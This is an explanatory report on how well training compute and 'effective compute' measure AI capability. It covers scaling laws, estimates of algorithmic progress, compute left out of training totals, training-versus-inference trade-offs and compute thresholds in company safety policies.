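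Benchmark curves may get their shape from how people design tests. Nobody publishes a test that models have already mastered, so scores start low. They must flatten out near 100%, and designers choose the difficulty so that this doesn't happen too soon. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. Even so, the logarithmic scale gives the simplest description of them. When compute is plotted logarithmically, the curves are symmetrical and have similar widths. On an ordinary scale they would be lopsided, and each later curve would be wider in proportion to the compute involved.

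That is a good reason to plot compute on a logarithmic scale, as researchers already do, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the graph are equal steps in intelligence. The exchange rate has even less support, because it compares whole benchmarks for AI with single questions for people. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions takes longer to master than any one of those questions, and its designer decides how much their difficulty varies.

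A more direct check, Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, gives a lower figure. It asks models IQ-type questions that it keeps off the internet. Their scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that is below the 25-to-100 range. Supporters of the argument regard this as an underestimate, because AI systems are much better at some kinds of question than at others and the weak areas lower the total. Comparing people is also not much help as a check, because two people 50 IQ points apart clearly don't differ tenfold in brain size or energy use. The argument therefore has to attribute most of the difference to how efficiently their brains work.

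### Ord's scaling paradox

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, it published a chart on which accuracy on competition maths rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of training compute. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore took several times as much compute as the one before. Ord notes that in computer science, needing exponentially more resources for linear gains usually suggests that a method is close to brute force.

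He makes the same criticism of the scaling law that Forethought reproduces from Kaplan and colleagues. If loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, and accuracy is defined as 1 ÷ loss, then

compute = k × accuracy^20

where k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. In the original graph, that is what it took to reduce the loss from 6 to 3. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord adds that halving it again would take another factor of a million. At fivefold growth a year, each halving would take nearly nine years. Better methods reduce k, but they leave the 20 alone, so the next doubling costs the same multiple as before.

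But "doubling the accuracy" depends on Ord's choice of scale. Loss is a logarithm, and exponentiating it gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. That number is about 403 at a loss of 6 and about 20 at a loss of 3. The same millionfold increase in compute therefore made the model 2 times better measured by loss, or about 20 times better measured by the number of tokens. Neither figure measures how much more useful the model became.

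Ord's paradox is that AI progress has been impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used. OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and roughly 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Most people saw a clear improvement at each step, but they would normally expect one from 70 times the resources. Ord explains that companies paid for this growth because they could still afford much larger runs and because income might grow much faster than technical measures of quality. A system that could do half of all human work would justify enormous spending, even if its last few points on a benchmark cost more than all the earlier ones.

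CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion about spending. It extrapolated that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version about 90%. People had already beaten both scores by using existing models more inventively. CSET also warned that a small improvement in performance might unlock a valuable or dangerous ability.

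### Sudden jumps

Researchers have disputed whether abilities appear suddenly as compute grows. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did so only at about 10^23 FLOP. If this pattern were typical, a tenfold increase in compute could make almost no difference at one scale and produce a new skill at another.

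Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produced most of these jumps. As with a maths problem of 20 steps, one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong, so steady improvement can look like a leap. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement was gradual. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also produced artificial "emergence" in simple image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

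They didn't claim that real jumps are impossible, and later work found some that survive a change of scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tracked their scores throughout. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even on a gradual score. In 2024, Schaeffer and several colleagues found another reason that scores are hard to predict from compute. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are hard to predict. This fits the later finding of Lourie and colleagues that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly as loss fell.

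A gradual score may be better for forecasting, but all-or-nothing scores are often closer to what people need. A program with one wrong character may not run at all, so it becomes useful only when the whole program works, even if the model's accuracy on each character had been improving smoothly. Equal gains in log-odds can also differ greatly in practical value. The gain of 0.79 associated with a tenfold increase in compute across 809 models raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 1% to only 2.2%.

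## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Compute fails the stability test because researchers keep finding better network designs, training procedures and data, so a given amount of compute produces more capability over time. The 50-fold fall in the compute used to reach a fixed MMLU-Pro score is one sign of this, and the densing law is a similar claim about parameters. To correct for the change, forecasters need the factor by which the training compute required for a fixed level of capability falls each year. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data.

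### Comparing models with equal scores

The most direct way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress is to choose a score, then find the first model that reached it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. Plotting these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates gives a falling line, and its slope is the rate.

Two models are enough for a rough version. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher, and Alibaba trained it with about a tenth of the compute. Over a full year, that pace would give a reduction of

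10^(12 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 40 times

However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the older one, so some of the compute saved in training is used for inference instead.

The comparison comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at every fifth point of the index for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The slopes varied wildly:

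| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9 times |
| 30 | 5 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | 26 times |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | 2 times |

The median across all the lines was 16 times a year. An average on the logarithmic scale, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 57 times a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

The line at 45 shows how the method can go wrong. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, though methods did not improve that much in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute for their capability, caused the high results. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The median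 therefore seems the safer figure.

Errors in the compute estimates also tend to exaggerate progress, because a model with underestimated compute is likely to set a false efficiency record. An early version of Scher's analysis put progress at about 200× a year, largely because of a couple of mistaken entries.

The result also depends on the target score, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out about an earlier study of image recognition. In that study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading model of 2012. Better methods would have looked less important with an easier target, which old methods could have reached with a little more compute. If the target had been much harder, old methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it, and nearly all the progress would have seemed to come from better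 methods.

### Separating better methods from more compute

The other approach is to fit a formula to many models at once, including models with different scores. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and their loss on standard collections of text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, but replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with effective amounts that grow every year:

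effective N = N × e^(g₁ × years)

effective D = D × e^(g₂ × years)

A newer model thus behaves like an older one with more parameters and more training text. Because compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency. The best fit had efficiency doubling every 8.4 months, which is

2^(12 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 2.7 times a year

and people usually round it to 3. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to between 1.8 and 6.3 times a year.

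The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this assumption clearly false and a potentially devastating problem. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could make the growth estimate much too high or too low.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues used their capability scores instead of loss. They supposed that

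capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. To keep the effect of compute apart from that of better methods, the researchers estimated k within three families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1) and got an average of 0.168. They then used this k to calculate b for other models. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect on capability as multiplying compute by

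e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is very sensitive to k, which measures how much extra compute helps. When k is lower, better methods must account for more of the progress. Llama 2 has the highest k, 0.20, which gives a rate of about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has the lowest, 0.12, which gives about 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

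Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but couldn't explain it. One possible reason is that the largest Llama 3.1 model was used to improve the smaller ones, which would make compute look less useful and so inflate the estimate of algorithmic progress.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Based on | Times less compute each year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
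| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with similar scores | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher, median | Models with similar scores, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| Scher, weighted average | The same models | 57 | |

The first two ranges come from 95% intervals, while the others show how much the result varied with the score chosen.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things as progress. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's figures also include later gains, such as those from training models to reason. They probably also include some tuning to benchmarks, which raises scores more than it improves models' other work.

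Scher separately measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a capability with less compute after someone has reached it. Followers know that the goal is achievable and can often learn from the leader's model. One way to do this is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the performance of a model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Developers at the frontier have no better model to imitate, so the catch-up rate is probably too high for forecasting the frontier. It is the right rate for estimating when a small company could train a model that matches today's best.

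Some well-known estimates look more consistent than these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They come from the 2024 estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the falling price of using models. Since they measure different things, their agreement may be partly a coincidence. In the Epoch AI essay, the writer's best guess is about 10-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, though the writer admits this guess could easily change.

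### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate also assumes that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models. They compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM, a leading design before the transformer appeared in 2017.

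To match a transformer at a modest level of loss, an LSTM needed about 8 times the compute. At a lower loss, which takes larger runs, it needed 29 times. The reason is that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one. The saving then grows in proportion to

C^(b/a − 1)

If b were 30% larger than a, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would double the saving, since 10^0.3 is about 2.

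Most of the later improvements depended little on scale. Removing four post-2017 changes from a modern transformer made it worse by about the same factor at every size tested. Improvements also overlapped, so their combined saving over the LSTM was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

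| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,400 times |

The savings from the first two innovations depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. The total saving in compute works out to a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012, not far below the 2024 estimate. But at 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over a decade, which is less than chips improved in that time.

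This is a problem for any single yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. A developer could train a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its design. Compared with an LSTM trained with the same compute, these models would become about 63% more efficient each year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. That would count as rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer had discovered nothing new. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the models would always be about twice as efficient, so their yearly progress would be zero.

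The size of the effect is quite uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and according to the Epoch AI essay, data may account for much of the progress. Still, Ho and colleagues had warned in 2024 that some innovations might help little in small runs. They extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency since 2014 but did not observe a gain that large anywhere in their data.

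### Multiplying compute by efficiency

Effective compute is an attempt to repair the measure by combining both kinds of growth:

effective compute = actual compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

If methods have become 6 times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 6 × 10^25 FLOP in last year's terms. With actual compute growing 5-fold a year, effective compute grows

5 × 6 = 30-fold a year

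The range of 1 to 50 for efficiency puts annual growth in effective compute anywhere from 5-fold to 250-fold. Over three years, this uncertainty compounds to a range of 125-fold to about 16-million-fold, with a central estimate of 27,000-fold. Growth in actual compute is at least roughly known.

The multiplication also treats the two kinds of growth as independent. If larger runs account for some of the efficiency gain, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, then a halt in compute growth would also slow efficiency growth, and effective compute would grow less than 6-fold a year.

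A deeper objection is that effective compute may be circular. In the method of Ho and colleagues, b is whatever part of a model's capability its compute doesn't explain:

b = capability − k × ln(training compute)

Relative to a reference model with quality b₀, the model's efficiency is e^((b − b₀)/k). Multiplying this by its training compute gives

effective compute = e^((capability − b₀) ÷ k)

When effective compute is calculated this way, the actual compute cancels out. Two models with the same capability score have the same effective compute, even if one took 10^24 FLOP to train and the other 10^26. The measure always ranks models correctly by capability, but only because it is the capability score in other units, so it can't serve as independent evidence of what a model can do.

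Defenders can reply that effective compute isn't circular if forecasters estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from earlier models, because their predictions can then be wrong. For example, a forecaster could estimate the rate from models up to 2024, multiply a 2026 model's training compute by two years of expected gains, and predict its score before anyone tests it. Cotra's forecast failed this kind of test because the rate she assumed was too low.

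Good results on past data don't show that a rate will hold in the future. The 2024 formula predicted the loss of held-out models quite well (R² of about 0.91), but the researchers held out one model at a time, so the fit could use newer models to predict older ones. A change in methods can also break a trend that looked steady. When Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend from September 2024, it slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models.

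DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year, someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10^23. Checking either prediction fairly requires the original set of benchmarks, because the index's makers change its tests over time.

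Experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues offer another way to avoid the circularity. Researchers can train old and new designs side by side, measure how much compute the new ones save, and apply that saving to a larger run before they know its results. But this only works if they know how the saving changes with scale.

Even a correct average rate would be a poor predictor of an individual model's efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency between models from the same company and period, which is more than a year of average progress by most of these estimates.

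### Multiples of effective compute as a trigger for testing

Thorough tests for dangerous abilities are slow, so AI companies have needed a rule for when to repeat them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One condition was a gain on automated tests in risky subjects equivalent to at least 4 times the effective compute. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model. Anthropic counted these techniques in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect.

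The growth rate determines how often the fourfold rule would apply. Effective compute quadruples in about five months at 30-fold growth a year, ten months at 5-fold, and three months at 250-fold. The six-month limit was therefore a sensible backup, but *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about the October 2024 version of the policy, objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition applied.

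Anthropic used easy-to-run automated tests to decide when to run more demanding ones, and expressed the result as a multiple of compute. The circularity does little harm here because the multiple didn't need to be independent of the test scores.

Using effective compute to predict dangerous abilities was harder. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a safety margin for sixfold scaling. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area to establish that margin, and that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence using its techniques.

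OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set a lower trigger. It called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 revision dropped the doubling threshold and instead covered new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version, 3.0, relies on published safety goals and on reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic's summaries of this version and of the updates up to May 2026 don't mention a multiple of effective compute. One threshold in the new policy is AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in April that this means progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity, so the company needs a way to measure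 capabilities to know whether AI has crossed the threshold.

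## Computation that training totals leave out

A model's training compute figure normally covers two stages, pre-training and post-training. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by teaching it to reason through problems or refuse harmful requests. Epoch AI adds the FLOP of the two stages. The sum counts every FLOP equally, regardless of how much it improves the model, and leaves out computation done in other models, in experiments, or in answering questions after training.

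In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that these gaps were widening. They estimated that pre-training took 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, so counting only pre-training left out little then. Developers have since moved more of the computation outside pre-training.

### Reasoning training

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, probably started from GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high (o1 on its longest thinking setting) scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, they scored 50% and 95%. The joint article suggests that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

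The compute figure, unlike the measured scores, is a guess. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute o1 took, and it isn't certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the extra compute at under 20%, and it assumed a range of 1% to 30% when estimating OpenAI's spending. The conclusion holds even at 30%. Across models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so 30% more compute would account for only one to two of the 29 points.

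Epoch AI also expressed the gain as an amount of compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then read off how much pre-training compute would have taken GPT-4o to o1's score on GPQA Diamond. The answer was about 9 times as much. The rate of 12 points per tenfold increase would give a very different figure:

10^(29 ÷ 12) ≈ 260 times

The GPT curve is probably steeper because each new GPT model used better methods as well as more compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring those improvements could make its estimate too low. So the 9 is a rough figure, though both numbers are far larger than the extra compute OpenAI probably used.

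Training accounts for only part of the gain, because o1 also writes much more before it answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the two effects, since users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The whole improvement was equivalent to using roughly ten times the pre-training compute, with training and longer thinking each contributing a factor of about three. Extended thinking made the model's answers 10 to 20 times as long, and training totals don't include that extra computation.

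A fixed multiplier for reasoning training wouldn't solve the weighting problem, because the benefit depends on the task. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked. They did little better at guessing where someone took a photo or at writing fiction, for example, while their gains in maths were large.

DeepSeek has published more than OpenAI. Its experimental model R1-Zero started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. According to the joint article, its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, though DeepSeek gives the starting score as 15.6%. By the article's estimate, this stage took a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training.

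That fifth may be too high. It comes from Epoch AI's estimate of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $1 million, for R1, the finished model. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000, which excludes the V3 base model, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Epoch AI calculates that V3's pre-training cost about $5.3 million, so by DeepSeek's figure the later training cost 5.5% as much. The share of FLOP could be lower still, because chips usually perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

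### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-5 very likely used less and offers an explanation.

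Until late 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. If the two stages take 100 units and 1 unit, tripling pre-training takes another 200 units, while tripling post-training takes only 2. Epoch AI estimates that with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, so each extra FLOP of post-training helped about 100 times as much. In its illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training and match a model made with the old methods by spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

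OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks that the company was under pressure from rivals and didn't have enough time, training problems or compute for experiments, and that a larger model needs more of all three. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

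Scaling up post-training takes little extra compute only while post-training is small. Once it also takes 100 units, tripling it takes as much extra compute as tripling pre-training. According to the joint article, compute for reasoning training grows about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grows four- or fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within months, and could then grow only as fast as total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

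GPT-5 may be a temporary exception to the ordering test, but it isn't the only exception. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 and didn't clearly outperform those models.

### Help from other models

Two more reasoning models scored impressively after little reinforcement learning, but both had also learned from reasoning written by other models, and their totals include none of the compute that taught those models to reason. Nvidia developed Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Llama 3.1 405B and trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 before applying reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took about 10^23 FLOP, under 1% of what Meta had used for pre-training. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written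 by OpenAI's o3-mini, and its reinforcement learning took under 0.01% of the compute used for pre-training.

In distillation, the larger model, or teacher, can supply both finished text and the probability of each possible next token at every position. Those probabilities give the student model much more information than the one token that actually came next. The usual total covers only the student's own training. A full account would also include the compute used to train the teacher and to produce those probabilities. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with Behemoth as their teacher, so Behemoth may have contributed a good deal to the state of the art through them, though it did little directly.

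Developers also use models to write training text. Microsoft had GPT-4o write much of the material for Phi-4, an ordinary language model, and the joint article estimates that this took about a quarter of Phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Phi-4 is an extreme case, known for its large share of synthetic data. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI had models build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also sort and filter human-written text, which can make the training data more useful without adding tokens.

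Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. In maths and coding, an ordinary program can often do this by comparing the result with a known answer or running the code. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers DeepSeek's models, reports that this was enough for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a final training stage for R1 in which DeepSeek added reward models, separate networks trained to score answers, to make it helpful and harmless as well. Building a reward model may require millions of sample answers. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The scoring compute missing from training totals was therefore close to zero for R1-Zero but may have been substantial for OpenAI's system, so no standard percentage can correct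 for it.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) adds another case, model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. If the developer counts only the new run, the total leaves out the computation used to train the smaller model.

### The experiments behind a training run

Before a company starts its final training run, it tests ideas at smaller scale and abandons some models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

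| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of video models, the share falls to about 12%. OpenAI's $5 billion comes from press reports and includes an assumption about how the company spreads its costs over several years. The shares also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the money, because chips sit idle more during research while engineers fix errors or wait between runs.

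Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

But experiments produce knowledge that others can use without repeating the work. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. If one company finds a good training recipe after a thousand experiments and a second company copies it exactly, the two models have the same abilities, but the first took far more compute, counting the experiments.

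### Trading training for thinking time

A developer can also leave a model as it is and let it do more work on each question. The simplest way is to ask repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand make it almost certain. This only helps if someone can easily recognise the right answer, for example by running a program against a set of tests.

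Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied this and several other techniques and estimated how much extra inference compute could replace training compute at the same performance:

| Type of task | Extra inference compute | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
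| Tasks that involve reasoning in steps or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, such as some coding problems and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

These estimates predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used newer data. He did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, though it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the larger ones. He calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but that would be a factor of 25. The correct figure is

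1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude

which is also within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave. He writes the two amounts of training compute as "10e24" and "10e25". Read literally, these mean 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but elsewhere he uses 1e24 for 10^24, so he probably meant 10^24 and 10^25. The ratio is ten either way.

Ruiloba Portilla sorted models into bands by training compute, averaged the ten best runs at each number of tokens, and estimated where each band's curve crossed 70%. The comparison is therefore between bands rather than two individual models. Most of the compute figures for closed models are estimates.

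Token counts also overstate the extra inference compute, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. A rough estimate of the overstatement assumes that both models have Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, that inference takes two operations per parameter per token, and that the token counts cover one pass through the test's 198 questions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
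|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Parameters | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| Tokens per question | 8,100 | 560 |
| Inference compute per question | 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP |

On these assumptions, the smaller model needs about 4.5 times as much inference compute, not 14. It saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training and uses an extra 1.15 × 10^15 FLOP per question, so it uses less compute overall until it has answered about 8 billion questions. (If the notation is read literally, the break-even point is about 25 billion.) The smaller model would therefore use less total compute for someone who wanted a few thousand hard problems solved, but more for a company with a popular chatbot, which would soon pass the break-even point.

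Companies with many users therefore often make the opposite trade and train a small model for much longer than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommends. Using that formula, Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that a model trained with about 16 times the compute can match the same performance with about a fifth of the compute per answer. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size, relative to what the formula recommends for the same training compute, has been falling by about 40% a year. A large training total may thus reflect an effort to reduce the compute per answer more than an effort to improve the answers.

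The trade has limits in both directions. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period, though usually at a higher number for newer models. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the trade could disappear near perfect performance. They tested programs that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves, and close to perfect play a program needed both enough training and enough search. Thinking for longer also can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model never stored.

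For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, the benefit of extra thinking depended on the task. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by about five times as many points as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service with tools, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more on harder benchmarks, so extra thinking is least able to make up for a small training run when the problems are difficult.

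### One model with two scores

Even training and inference compute together don't determine what a model achieves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few moves a player needs compared with people. Models play through a harness, the software that shows them the game and controls what they can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day OpenAI released the model in September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

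The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. The two headline scores come from different thinking settings, so a fair comparison looks at one setting at a time:

| Thinking setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
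| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

OpenAI trained Astra once, so its training total is the same for every score in the table. Adding inference compute to the total would make the mismatch between compute and scores worse, since the higher-scoring runs used less of it. Where Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same setting, the runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens because Astra could remember what it had already worked out.

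Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

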